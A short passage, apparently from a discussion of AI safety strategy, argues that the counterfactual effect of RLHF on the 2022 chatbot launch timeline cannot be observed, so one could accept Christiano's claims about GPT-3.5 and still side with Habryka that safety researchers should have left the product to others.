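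Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF, including when a rival would have launched a similar chatbot, how investors would have responded to a ruder one, and whether researchers faced with worse-behaved models would have looked for deeper solutions. The estimates of days and weeks depend on these unknowns, so someone could accept everything Christiano says about the GPT-3.5 models and still agree with Habryka that safety researchers should have left the product to someone else.
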